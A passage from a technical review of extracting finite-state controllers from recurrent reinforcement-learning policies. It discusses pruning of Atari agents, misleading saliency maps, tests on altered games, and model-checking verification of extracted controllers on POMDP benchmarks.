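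The Space Invaders and Seaquest results are odd. After pruning, the larger Space Invaders machine has 1,301 states and scores about 52,000. If it visited each state once, it would have to score 40 points per step, but an ordinary alien is worth at most 30. It must therefore repeat a loop many times, clearing wave after wave with the same moves. The Seaquest machine that scores 390,000 has 1,896 states after pruning, or about 206 points per state, so it very likely loops too. If that is right, it is a more surprising finding than a memorized recording, because a loop only works if the game is in a suitable state each time the loop restarts. The appendix gives only the numbers. Drawings of these loops would help to rule out a mistake in the evaluation.

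### Whether determinism makes the result trivial

An obvious objection is that these results were inevitable, since replaying the agent's own moves in a deterministic game always reproduces its score. Good sequences of moves aren't hard to find, either. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the Brute, the memorizing search described above, beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

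Danesh and colleagues anticipate the objection. They reply that a network won't necessarily learn a fixed sequence just because one exists, and that theirs did not, since the extracted machines branched on observations. They had expected the networks to use the screen to get a more compact and general policy, but found that the networks used it in a way that made no difference.

The reply is stronger than it looks because a pruned machine can't simply replay the recording, though they don't make this point. Suppose the original machine visits a state twice, leaving by exit A the first time and exit B the second. The recording contains both exits, but the pruned machine has only one. If it keeps A, it repeats the same loop for the rest of the game, and if it keeps B, it skips everything that happened between the two visits. Either way, the play departs from the recording, and the machine still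 has to maintain the score. This happened repeatedly in Pong, where one loop won round after round.

How much the pruning test proves depends on how often the machine revisits the same states, which varies a lot between games. Pruning removed 29% of the states in Pong but only about 4% in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the pruned machine mostly follows the recorded path. Boxing's machine had nothing to prune, so the test provides no evidence for that game.

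The test also covers only one episode, because a deterministic machine produces the same episode every time it runs. A harmless cut therefore shows only that this episode didn't need the branch. The Pong branch might have mattered if the ball had started somewhere quite different. A harmless cut also doesn't show that the original network could play with the screen blanked out, because the frame enters the GRU at every step, including the steps where the machine has only one recorded successor. The 2018 Bowling network, whose features QBN happened to give every frame the same code, is still better evidence on that question. Random events are the natural next test, but the researchers' first attempts at stochastic Atari produced machines that were too complex to analyze.

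### Whether attention maps mislead

Danesh and colleagues argue that the maps other researchers use to explain game-playing agents can mislead. A map that highlights the ball in Pong may convince a viewer that the agent is watching the right thing, even if the network responds to the ball for no useful reason and, as they put it, "might as well have been ignoring the screen". They add that earlier analyses of Atari agents lead readers to believe that observations play a key role.

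This is a little unfair to one of those analyses, which shares two authors with the paper. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred one small patch of the frame at a time and measured how much the output of a recurrent A3C agent changed. As the ball approached in Pong, the output was most sensitive to blurring around the agent's own paddle and barely sensitive to blurring the ball, which stood out only after the kill shot. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the deterministic game and had overfitted to its opponent, which is close to what pruning later suggested.

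In Space Invaders, by contrast, the highlighting settled on one alien before the agent shot at it, and Greydanus and colleagues took this as a sophisticated aiming strategy. The pruned Space Invaders machines seem to contradict this, since they shoot without using what is on the screen. But the two findings come from different networks, and both could be true even of the same network. An agent may learn to aim during training, and if the game never varies, the resulting sequence of shots will then work without any input from the screen.

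*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) supports the general worry. It collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps to explain agents, and found further experimental evidence for only three. Atrey and colleagues then altered the games. In Breakout, a map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, as if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, but the highlighting didn't follow when they moved the tunnel. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. When they reset the number, randomized it, froze it or made it count down, the agent earned less, usually because it died early. The maps hardly changed, so they could not be used to predict which alterations would hurt most. This agent depended on a part of the screen that has no bearing on good play, whereas removing the Pong machine's dependence on the ball did not hurt its play.

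A more basic problem is that some saliency maps depend little on the network's output layer, which turns its features into a value for each action. Such maps are poor evidence of why the agent preferred one action to another. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, replaced the weights of trained agents with random ones, starting at the output layer, and compared the maps before and after. A faithful map should change a great deal, but maps made with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended much less on the output layer than maps made by covering patches.

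Maps can still be useful when paired with an experiment. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the highlighting on each object in a game and tracked the totals through training. In Breakout, DQN and its relative QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of the total on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly their whole score at times during training, while A2C and PPO played as before. Changing the score display or the wall, which none of the agents had attended to, had no measurable effect on any of them.

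They agree with Danesh and colleagues that attention totals alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature. But their experiment changes the game, not the agent, so it can detect a dependence that functional pruning misses. For example, an open-loop Breakout machine would score the same with bricks of any colour, but the network it was extracted from might not.

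## Tasks with random events, and evidence from altered games

In the previous section's Atari games, some fixed sequence of moves always matches the agent's score. Random events remove that guarantee, as a small example from Murphy shows. From the starting state, an agent can go down, which earns 20 whatever it does next, or up, which leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, moving up again earns 30 and moving down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A fixed plan that begins with "up" earns 15 on average, so the best fixed plan is to go down for 20. An agent that checks which state it has reached before choosing its second move can go up first and earn 30 every time.

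Danesh and colleagues ran functional pruning on three control tasks that vary from one episode to the next. This tested whether pruning turns every policy into a fixed sequence, regardless of the task. If it did, the Atari result would mean little.

### CartPole and Acrobot

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole hinged to the top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right. It earns a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. In Acrobot, two linked rods hang from a pivot, with a motor only at the joint between them. The agent has to swing the free end up to a given height and loses a point for each step it takes. In Lunar Lander, a harder task, the agent lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none.

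Each observation in these tasks is a short list of numbers instead of an image, so the networks have two small ordinary layers in place of the convolutional ones, followed by the same kind of GRU as on Atari. The table lists the bottleneck size for the memory first, then the size for the observation features.

| Task and bottleneck sizes | Decision points, before and after pruning | States, before and after pruning | Score of the original, pruned and minimized machines |
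|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 4 and 4 | 6, then 2 | 7, then 4 | 500, 500, 500 |
| CartPole, 8 and 8 | 7, then 2 | 8, then 4 | 500, 500, 500 |
| Acrobot, 4 and 4 | 9, then 2 | 12, then 4 | −77.1, −80.7, −80 |
| Acrobot, 8 and 8 | 79, then 2 | 42, then 4 | −77.1, −79.9, −86 |
| Lunar Lander, 32 and 32 | 195, then 184 | 1,426, then 1,387 | 180.4, 172.2, 165 |
| Lunar Lander, 32 and 64 | 249, then 230 | 1,389, then 1,321 | 204.9, 197.3, 147 |

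The 79 decision points in the second Acrobot row must be a misprint, because a machine with 42 states can have at most 42.

The pruned CartPole machine spends most of its time in two states, one that pushes left and one that pushes right. It stays in the left state until the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, then switches to the right state. It switches back based on both the pole's velocity and its angle. This is a sensible way to balance a pole, since pushing the cart in the direction the pole is falling brings the cart back underneath it.

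The Acrobot machine also alternates between two states. One applies a torque of −1, which lifts both rods. The machine switches to a torque of +1 when the velocity of the lower joint turns positive, which Danesh and colleagues take to mean that the lower rod can rise no further. This torque adds to the pull of gravity on the way down. The machine switches back when the upper rod can rise no further. Each swing adds momentum until the end of the lower rod reaches the target height. The pruned machine needs about three more steps than the original, a loss within the tolerance the researchers had set.

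Pruning therefore does not always produce an open-loop policy. All four of these machines kept two decision points after pruning, and both points depend on quantities that a person would also use. A fixed sequence of actions could not balance the pole in CartPole, where the starting position varies and a small error grows until the pole falls.

These machines are easy to read partly because the tasks have named inputs, such as "pole velocity". Danesh and colleagues could therefore plot the observations at a decision point against the two most influential inputs and see the rule. An Atari frame, by contrast, has 6,400 unnamed pixels. The tasks are also a weak test of memory. Their observations already include velocities as well as positions, so a policy without memory could solve both tasks. The machines still need at least two states, one for each action they use.

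### Lunar Lander

Pruning removed only 11 of the 195 decision points in one Lunar Lander machine and 19 of the 249 in the other. Danesh and colleagues conclude from this that the observations matter strategically in this task. The height above the ground was usually the most influential input, but at the first decision point the horizontal and vertical velocities determine which of three branches the machine takes. Each branch leads to a state that fires a different engine. The position of the craft and the contact of its legs with the ground have little influence there, though they matter later in the landing.

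The researchers could not describe the whole machine concisely. It has more than 180 decision points and is closer to a log of many landings than to a rule. The extracted machine still works, but it doesn't provide the short explanation that motivates the method.

The minimized machines scored lower than the pruned ones, by 15 points with the smaller bottleneck and 58 with the larger. The most likely cause is empty cells in the transition table. Each landing is different, so the machine soon reaches cells that minimization filled without evidence. Minimization also merged more states in the machine that lost more points, reducing it from 1,389 states to 19, while the other went from 1,426 to 41. But the results include no measure of how much scores vary between landings, and two machines are too few to establish a trend.

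### The failure on stochastic Atari

Danesh and colleagues also tried Atari games with random events but could not analyze the resulting machines. State sequences from different episodes overlapped a little, but most states appeared in only one episode. The researchers report no scores or state counts for these games, and they offer two possible explanations for the result.

The first is that the method is too weak. A random event might shift the ball by a pixel, and the resulting slight change in the memory vector can produce a new code. The next memory depends on that code, so two episodes may never return to the same sequence of codes even if the agent plays them alike. The QBN's training does not reward it for giving similar situations the same code.

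The second explanation is that the machines are accurate and the policies really are like this. A network might store many open-loop patterns and match each new frame to the nearest one. If so, even a better extraction method would not find a small machine, and the remedy would be to train the networks differently.

The design of Hudák and colleagues suggests a way to tell the two apart. Their network has a preset number of memory states and learns to reproduce the original policy's actions instead of its memory vectors. If such a network kept its score on stochastic Atari with a few dozen states, the thousands of disjoint states would be an artifact of the quantization. If the score rose steadily with the number of states, that would be evidence for stored patterns, though a policy that tracks a continuous quantity very finely could produce the same result.

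### What sticky actions do to a fixed sequence

Evidence from outside the extraction literature helps to show what Atari agents learn when their games contain random events. The most common source of randomness is sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues designed as a test for memorized play. If ς is the probability of a repeat, normally 0.25, a newly chosen action starts k frames late with probability (1 − ς) × ς^k. It starts on time in 75% of cases and one frame late in 19%. (The paper prints ς and 1 − ς the other way round, which would make a late start the usual case.)

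The disturbance is mild for an agent that can see its effects. If each choice lasts four frames, the chance that a whole choice has no effect is 0.25⁴, or one in 256. The agent can also switch actions. In Q\*bert, where one wrong hop takes the player off a pyramid, it can stop pressing the joystick before it lands near the edge, whereas under a random delay the old action would continue. A fixed sequence cannot adjust, so small delays add up until its moves no longer fit the game.

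Random starting positions are a weaker test. Some researchers start each game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, but Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway and that the game stays deterministic afterwards. Methods like the Brute, their memorizing search, still do well with these random starts.

With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 1,132 to 428 in Beam Rider and from 621 to 81 in Seaquest, similar to its drops in the games described earlier. DQN's score changed little, from 4,687 to 4,552 in Beam Rider and from 1,397 to 1,431 in Seaquest. A simpler learner with hand-designed features lost between 1% and 19% of its score across the five test games.

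Machado and colleagues retrained DQN in the random version of each game, so these numbers show that it can learn to cope with sticky actions. They do not show that a network trained in a deterministic game would cope with them. An earlier study by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, suggests that it might not. Agents trained in the deterministic setting scored higher there than agents trained with random disturbances, but did much worse under several mild kinds of randomness. The networks in the pruning experiments were all trained in deterministic games, so what they learned may not be typical of agents trained with sticky actions.

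### Open-loop control without determinism

Open-loop behaviour is not always a sign of memorization. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim with policies that ignore the robot's state. Each joint i follows its own wave:

q_i(t) = a_i × sin(θ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

Here q_i is the target position of the joint, a_i is the size of its swing, b_i is its centre and φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ_i advances at one speed while the sine is positive and another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. A search algorithm tries different values for these numbers and keeps those that give the highest total reward. The target positions could be computed before the robot moves.

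Raffin and colleagues compared this baseline with standard learning algorithms on five tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator. They ran each method 10 times for a million steps. The standard algorithms included PPO, which Allchin's experiments also used, and SAC, which is stronger for continuous movements.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Open-loop waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 |
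| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 |

The waves beat PPO on three tasks and SAC on one. PPO's scores and margins of error are identical for Hopper and Walker, which looks like a copying mistake, so the comparison on one of those tasks is unreliable. SAC is well ahead on the other four tasks, so feedback can help a lot on most of the tasks. The baseline is also only partly open-loop, because a low-level controller reads the position and speed of each joint and applies the torque that brings it towards its target. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually have one.

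Their test of faulty sensors is closer to the question about Atari agents. They corrupted the first number in the observation by adding noise or by fixing it at zero or at a large constant, and SAC's score dropped quickly. When they trained SAC with noise on that input from the start, it learned to ignore the input and still scored well, so the ordinary SAC policy had depended on a signal it didn't need. The Pong machine similarly branched on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position, though that branch did no harm.

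The waves were unaffected by the faulty sensors but lost points when random pushes hit the robot. Raffin and colleagues then moved both policies from a simulator to a four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the robot, because its rapid, jerky commands did not transfer to the robot. The waves' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. A fixed rhythm can therefore work on a physical robot, where conditions never repeat exactly, as long as the robot doesn't fall, because the waves cannot get it back on its feet.

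### Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents exploit this predictability. They built agents that choose actions from named quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and converted them into decision trees. The tree for Pong moved the agent's paddle mainly according to its distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

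In 100,000 frames of play by a random player, sampled every 10 frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal.

Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary deep networks, which see four stacked frames and had trained with sticky actions, on a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but plays as before. The networks' scores fell to the level of random play, although maps of the influential pixels had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested a sound strategy. Delfosse and colleagues also retrained their own agents with the opponent removed from the inputs. These agents played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden, so good play does not require seeing the opponent.

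The collapse alone doesn't prove that the deep networks follow the paddle, because a picture with one paddle missing is unlike anything in their training, and a network can fail on unfamiliar pictures for many reasons. A second version, "lazy enemy", avoids part of this problem. Both paddles are visible and look normal, but the opponent stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The game should be easier, yet *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score of PPO agents fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Random play scored −20.1. PPO agents trained on the lazy version from the start reached 18.1, so the network can track the ball when the opponent's paddle stops being a useful guide.

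The human comparison is weak for this game. People lost heavily to both opponents, averaging −13.7 against the normal one and −12.2 against the lazy one, and these averages come from as few as three players.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) repeated the lazy-enemy test with six algorithms trained on 200 million frames. DQN fell from 19 to −15, PPO fell from 18 to −15, and three others ended between −13 and −18. IMPALA, which uses a larger network, fell only from 9 to 6, with overlapping margins of error. Following the opponent's paddle is thus common among Pong agents but not universal, and the score in the normal game doesn't reveal it, since the highest-scoring agents were among those that failed.

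### Altered versions of other games

The lazy enemy is one of more than 200 changes in a collection that Blüml and colleagues use to test trained agents. They make the changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. Each agent trains only on the original game, with sticky actions, and then plays both versions for 30 episodes. The table gives typical scores in the original game, then in the altered one.

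| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92, then −2 | 99, then −1 | 94, then −3 |
| Boxing, players swap positions | 92, then 47 | 99, then 57 | 94, then 94 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123, then 144 | 391, then 413 | 303, then 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123, then 4 | 391, then 4 | 303, then 76 |
| Bowling, player shifted | 34, then 36 | 67, then 63 | 45, then 39 |
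| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669, then 19 | 13,525, then 0 | 6,244, then 0 |

People handled the altered games much better. Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 participants, had each practise one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, and tested them on the original and on one altered version. Average scores rose in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaces the maze.

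The Boxing and Breakout rows are strong evidence that the agents in the table use the picture on the screen. Changing the player's colour does not change the rules, so an agent that played a fixed sequence of punches would score as before. Danesh and colleagues' conclusion that their Boxing policy relies on memory instead of observations therefore does not extend to these agents.

In Breakout, PPO played as well with red bricks but lost nearly all its score when the paddle and ball turned red. Beylier and colleagues also found that their PPO agents ignored brick colour. Their DQN agents did not ignore it, but the DQN agents in the table coped with red bricks, perhaps because the two tests used different colours or because DQN's dependence on the bricks appears and disappears during training.

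The evidence fits the machines best in Bowling. Shifting the player barely changed the scores, as one would expect from the 2018 Bowling network, which needed no information from the screen. But an agent that saw the shift and adjusted its aim would give the same result. The fit is poor in Freeway. The 2018 network held the joystick up and scored 21, while PPO agents in the *HackAtari* experiments averaged 31.4 and dropped to 24.6 when all the cars had the same colour, so they were responding to the cars.

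Results from Ms. Pac-Man are relevant to the puzzle of the disjoint states. In the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO's score fell from 2,312 to 456 when the maze changed, though PPO agents trained on the varied mazes scored 2,228. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents follow a remembered pattern instead of navigating. Since they trained with sticky actions, the pattern must work despite small disturbances, which is roughly what Danesh and colleagues' second explanation predicts. However, the result doesn't settle the matter, because a policy that had learned good local reactions to the walls and corners of one maze would also fail in a new one.

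### Whether Pong agents use the screen

Koul and colleagues interpreted the smallest machine they extracted for Pong as a policy that needs only the current frame. Pruning showed that a fixed sequence of moves can win every point without any frames. The altered games suggest a third explanation, that the agents do use the screen but many of them rely on the wrong object.

The hidden-opponent test gives the clearest evidence that the agents use the screen. The opponent still plays, so a policy that ignores the screen, such as a memorized sequence of moves, would score the same as before. The scores of the PPO and DQN agents collapsed, so their moves depended on the screen. The lazy-enemy test can't show this on its own, because it changes how the rally unfolds and could also defeat a memorized sequence.

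These results don't contradict the pruned machines, since the networks learned under different conditions. In the extraction experiments, the networks trained in a deterministic game and received one frame at a time, with a recurrent memory, so they could succeed by counting steps. The networks in the altered-game experiments received four frames and had no memory beyond them, so they couldn't keep count. They also trained with sticky actions, which would soon have made a count wrong. The findings from the pruned machines shouldn't be generalized to Atari agents as a whole, and Danesh and colleagues limit their claim to deterministic games.

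In both lines of evidence, two signals coincide during normal play, so the score can't show which one the network uses. In deterministic Pong, the same frame always appears at the same step. With sticky actions, the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height. Maps that highlight regions of the frame don't help much either. In custom versions of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that the attention of A2C agents settled first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle and finally on the agent's own paddle. That result could support almost any account of the strategy.

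A machine extracted from an agent that follows the opponent's paddle would probably not reveal this habit either. Its observation symbols stand for whole frames, and the ball and the opponent's paddle are high in the same frames. The differential attention map for the Pong machine highlighted the ball and the tips of both paddles together, much like the maps that misled observers of the other agents.

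Hiding the opponent would also be an informative test for the deterministic networks. The pruned Pong machine would still win 21 points, because its moves don't depend on the frame and the opponent would play as usual, but the original network might not. If the original network lost, that would mean it uses the screen even though it could win without that input, just as the SAC policy used a sensor that it could have learned to ignore. Neither extraction team reports trying this test.

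## Checking extracted controllers against a formal model

A score covers only the episodes played. If a task has a complete mathematical description, a program can compute the exact probability that a finite-state controller succeeds, taking every possible course of events into account. This is not practical for a recurrent network, so several groups have used quantized bottlenecks, or methods derived from them, to turn networks into controllers. They mainly want a controller they can check, and care less than Koul and colleagues did about whether a person can read it.

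### From a controller to a Markov chain

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory states, including a start state, and two functions. The function α(a | n, z) gives the probability of action a in memory state n after observation z. The function δ(n′ | n, z) gives the probability that the next memory state is n′. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021), the memory update also depends on the action.

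Suppose the task is a POMDP whose probabilities are all known, and that each true state s produces one observation z. The pair (s, n) then determines the probabilities of everything that happens next. These pairs form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with fixed probabilities and has no choices left to make. Hudák and colleagues write the probability of moving from one pair to another as

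P(s′, n′ | s, n) = δ(n′ | n, z) × Σ_a α(a | n, z) × T(s′ | s, a)

where T contains the POMDP's own transition probabilities. Let x(s, n) be the probability of eventually reaching the goal from the pair (s, n). It is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. Everywhere else it is the average of its values at the next pairs:

x(s, n) = Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) × x(s′, n′)

This gives one linear equation per pair. A model checker such as Storm or PRISM builds the chain and solves the equations. It can also check requirements written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "touch no obstacle until you reach the goal".

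If the controller is a recurrent network, its memory is a continuous vector, so there are infinitely many pairs of model state and memory to check. Rounding in the computer makes the number finite but still far too large to enumerate, since 32 units of 32 bits each have 2^1024 possible settings. Other researchers have encoded networks directly as logical or numerical constraints. According to Carr and colleagues, these methods scale exponentially with network size and depend on a simple type of unit, which rules out gated memory.

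A network has to be tested by simulation instead. Hudák and colleagues usually used more than 2,000 test episodes for each network. If 85% of 2,000 episodes succeed, the true success rate is probably within 1.6 percentage points of 85%, but a failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would most likely go unseen.

### An example with five states

Carr and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with a five-state POMDP. The agent starts with equal probability in one of three states, all of which look "blue". The other two states are the goal and a state that the agent cannot leave. The agent must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.9. Going up reaches the goal directly from one blue state, and going down does so from another. From the third, the agent has to go up and then down.

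A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds from only one of the three starts, so the model checker returns a probability of 1/3. A controller with two memory states can alternate by going up in state 0, going down in state 1, and switching states after each move. This controller meets the requirement of a success probability of at least 0.9. Each start has a probability of 1/3 and the moves are deterministic, so meeting the requirement means that it succeeds from all three starts.

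The alternating controller is an open-loop policy. Its memory records only whether the last move was up or down, and it observes nothing else useful until the episode ends. A controller with one memory state could also choose its moves at random, but Carr and colleagues calculate only the always-up case.

### Extract, verify and repair

Carr and colleagues embed the extraction in a loop that tries to repair a controller when it fails:

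1. Compute the best policy for an agent that can see the true state. Use this policy as an expert to generate sequences of observations and actions, and train a recurrent network to imitate them.
2. Insert a small QBN into the network just before its action layer, run the network, and record a table of memory codes, observations and actions.
3. Combine the resulting controller with the POMDP and run the model checker. If the controller meets the requirement, stop.
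4. If it fails, collect the critical pairs, meaning the combinations of memory state and true state from which the controller falls short.
5. Measure how random the controller's choices are at the critical pairs. Depending on the result, either retrain the network on new data or add a unit to the QBN, then return to step 2 or 3.

The measure in step 5 is entropy. For a choice among k actions with probabilities μ(a), it is

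H = −Σ μ(a) log_k μ(a)

It is 0 if the controller always takes the same action and 1 if all k actions are equally likely. Carr and colleagues average it over the critical pairs and compare the average with a threshold, which is 0.5 in their example.

If the entropy is high, the loop adds training data. The controller is choosing almost arbitrarily where the choice matters, and Carr and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is extrapolating from inputs it has not seen. If the entropy is low, the loop adds memory, because the controller is decisive but wrong and may be treating different situations as one. In the five-state example, the always-up controller has an entropy of 0, so the loop adds memory and finds the alternating controller. The earlier conference paper, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, is inconsistent on this rule. Its introduction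 links high entropy to more training, its outline links high entropy to more memory, and a later passage gives nearly the same condition for both. The 2021 version uses the rule given here throughout.

High entropy doesn't always mean too little data, though. In the five-state example, the expert sees the true state, so it goes up from two of the starts and down from the other. A network that imitates it perfectly goes up with probability 0.67 at the first "blue". That choice has an entropy of 0.92, well above the threshold, and more data from the same expert would not lower it. Carr and colleagues partly address this by also changing the expert. At the critical states, they solve a small optimization problem to choose one set of action probabilities for all the states that share an observation, maximizing the lowest of their success probabilities. The new training sequences also start from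 the critical states.

The position of the QBN may also make the controller behave differently from the network, even before anyone merges states. Koul and colleagues feed the rounded memory back into the GRU, but Carr and colleagues place the QBN in front of the action layer, which suggests that the network's own loop still carries the unrounded vector. They acknowledge that the same code, action and observation can then lead to different next codes. They could represent this with random memory updates, but decided the extra sampling was not worthwhile because more memory had much the same effect.

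### Results on mazes and grids

The experiments compare the extracted controllers with general-purpose POMDP solvers and with an earlier method by the same group, in which a person designs the memory structure. These are the results in the 2020 paper, with costs for the first four tasks (lower is better) and success probabilities for the last:

| Task | Best general solver | Handcrafted memory | Extracted controller |
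|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.33 |
| Maze(5) | 12.04 | 14.40 | 13.29 |
| Maze(10) | out of memory | 100.21 | 23.02 |
| Grid(25) | out of memory | 531.05 | 35.32 |
| Navigation(20) | out of memory | 0.96 | 0.98 |

In the Maze tasks, the agent sees only the walls next to it and has to work out which corridor it is in. The extracted controller for Maze(10) has five memory states and the handcrafted one has 11, so the difference comes from how the controllers use their memory, not how much they have. In Navigation(20), an agent and a moving obstacle share a 20 × 20 grid, giving 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations of positions. PRISM's solver for POMDPs ran out of memory on the 5 × 5 version, which has 625 combinations. The 2021 paper adds a 30 × 30 grid, where the controller succeeds with probability 0.97 after 17 hours of computation. The 40 × 40 grid exceeded the time limit of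 about 28 hours.

For grids of 20 × 20 and above, Carr and colleagues trained the network on data from a 10 × 10 grid. The agent only sees which neighbouring cells contain obstacles, so the observations mean the same thing on a grid of any size. The model checker still tested the controller on the full grid. As long as this check is exact, the training data can come from any source.

Some of the general claims are too strong. The 2020 paper describes the extracted controllers as within 2% of the optimum, but the one for Maze(5) is 10% worse than the best known solution. The probability for the 10 × 10 grid also changed from 0.90 in the first paper to 0.85 in the second, although the running times are identical to a hundredth of a second. Small differences in these tables therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

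The clearest weakness is in RockSample, where a simulated Mars rover must decide which rocks to drill. The rover can check a rock's quality from a distance, and a good policy does so before driving over. But the expert sees everything, so it never checks a rock, and the network's training data had no examples of checking. Carr and colleagues had to force the expert to check the nearest rock occasionally. Even so, the extracted controller earned 15.00 on one version, against 19.23 for a standard solver and 18.40 for the handcrafted memory. Verification gave this controller's exact value but could not supply the information-gathering missing from the data.

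Checking takes little time compared with the rest of the loop. On the 5 × 5 grid, the loop took 312 seconds, of which training the network took 66%, extracting and applying the controller took 26%, and model checking took 0.7%.

### Probabilities known only within a range

Model checking gives exact results for the model, but the model may not match the real task. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) replaces each uncertain probability with an interval. In one of its tasks, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft, and the probability that a pilot responds lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The aim is a controller that does well even with the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

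The method trains a recurrent network for one choice of probabilities and extracts a controller. It then computes the controller's exact worst-case cost over all the intervals, finds a choice of probabilities that is bad for this controller, trains the network further on that choice, and repeats. The calculation lets the worst-case probabilities depend on the controller's memory state, which no real environment can do, so the result is a safe upper limit on the cost.

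Galesloot and colleagues also avoid empty cells in the transition table. They turn each memory state back into a vector and run the network once for every possible observation, instead of recording transitions during play. Some of the resulting entries describe situations that never arise, and the network's output there may be meaningless. This does little harm here because the model checker counts only the situations that the controller can reach in the model. If a bad entry matters, it raises the computed cost. The method requires a short list of possible observations, which Atari games don't have.

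Galesloot and colleagues compared three ways of grouping the hidden vectors into memory states. They trained a QBN on the finished network's vectors, trained another together with the network, and ran k-means++, a clustering algorithm that puts each vector in the group with the nearest centre. k-means++ worked best overall, and the QBN trained together with the network was the least stable. In the aircraft task, the k-means++ controllers had a median worst-case cost of 103.3 over 20 runs. The best earlier method, which directly optimizes a controller of a fixed size, reached 116.0 with three memory states and 116.6 with nine. No policy can get below 94.2. In another task, Intercept, the earlier method with three memory states was better. Galesloot and colleagues suggest that the reason could be their expert, which neglects information-gathering, as with the rover and its rocks.

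### Choosing the number of memory states

Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, trains a recurrent network without an expert. It uses the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO in a fast simulator built from the model, then extracts a controller and verifies it with Storm. The network can learn to gather information because it learns from its own experience, and training doesn't require solving the model first.

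They also replaced the QBN because its number of possible codes grows exponentially, its memory updates can't be random, and its straight-through gradients are biased.

The lack of random updates matters for a small controller because it can increase the number of memory states needed. A controller that has to wait about ten steps needs ten memory states to count them. If its updates can be random, it can use a single state that it leaves with probability 0.1 at each step, and it will wait ten steps on average.

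In Lexpop's replacement, the researcher chooses the number of memory states, K. At each step a network computes K scores, p_1 to p_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The next memory state is a random draw from these probabilities. A draw has no useful slope, so gradient descent can't pass through it directly. The Gumbel softmax technique gets around this in two stages. It first adds an independent random number g_i to each score, taken from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel. Picking the state with the highest total p_i + g_i is then mathematically the same as drawing from the softmax probabilities. The second stage replaces "pick the highest" with a smooth version,

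y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

where τ is a temperature. For example, suppose the three scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the random numbers are 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3. The totals are 1.2, 0.9 and −1.3. With τ = 1, the output is (0.55, 0.41, 0.05), a blend of memory states. With τ = 0.1, it is (0.95, 0.05, 0.00), which is almost a clean choice of the first state. Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

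The gradient is now the true gradient of the smooth network, but that network only approximates the final controller, which must be in exactly one memory state at a time. Lexpop therefore also has an approximation error, which it keeps small by lowering the temperature.

Lexpop trains its extraction network on about a million recorded steps of the policy's observations and actions, without using the policy's memory vectors. The network's memory states therefore show how much memory is enough to imitate the policy, but they need not correspond to anything in the policy's own memory.

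### How close three memory states come

Hudák and colleagues limited the controllers to three memory states for single problems. They compared the controllers with the original networks and with SAYNT, a leading planner that searches for controllers directly in the model. SAYNT had 30 minutes per problem. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are success probabilities.

| Problem | States | Observations | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Three-state controller (exact) |
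|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
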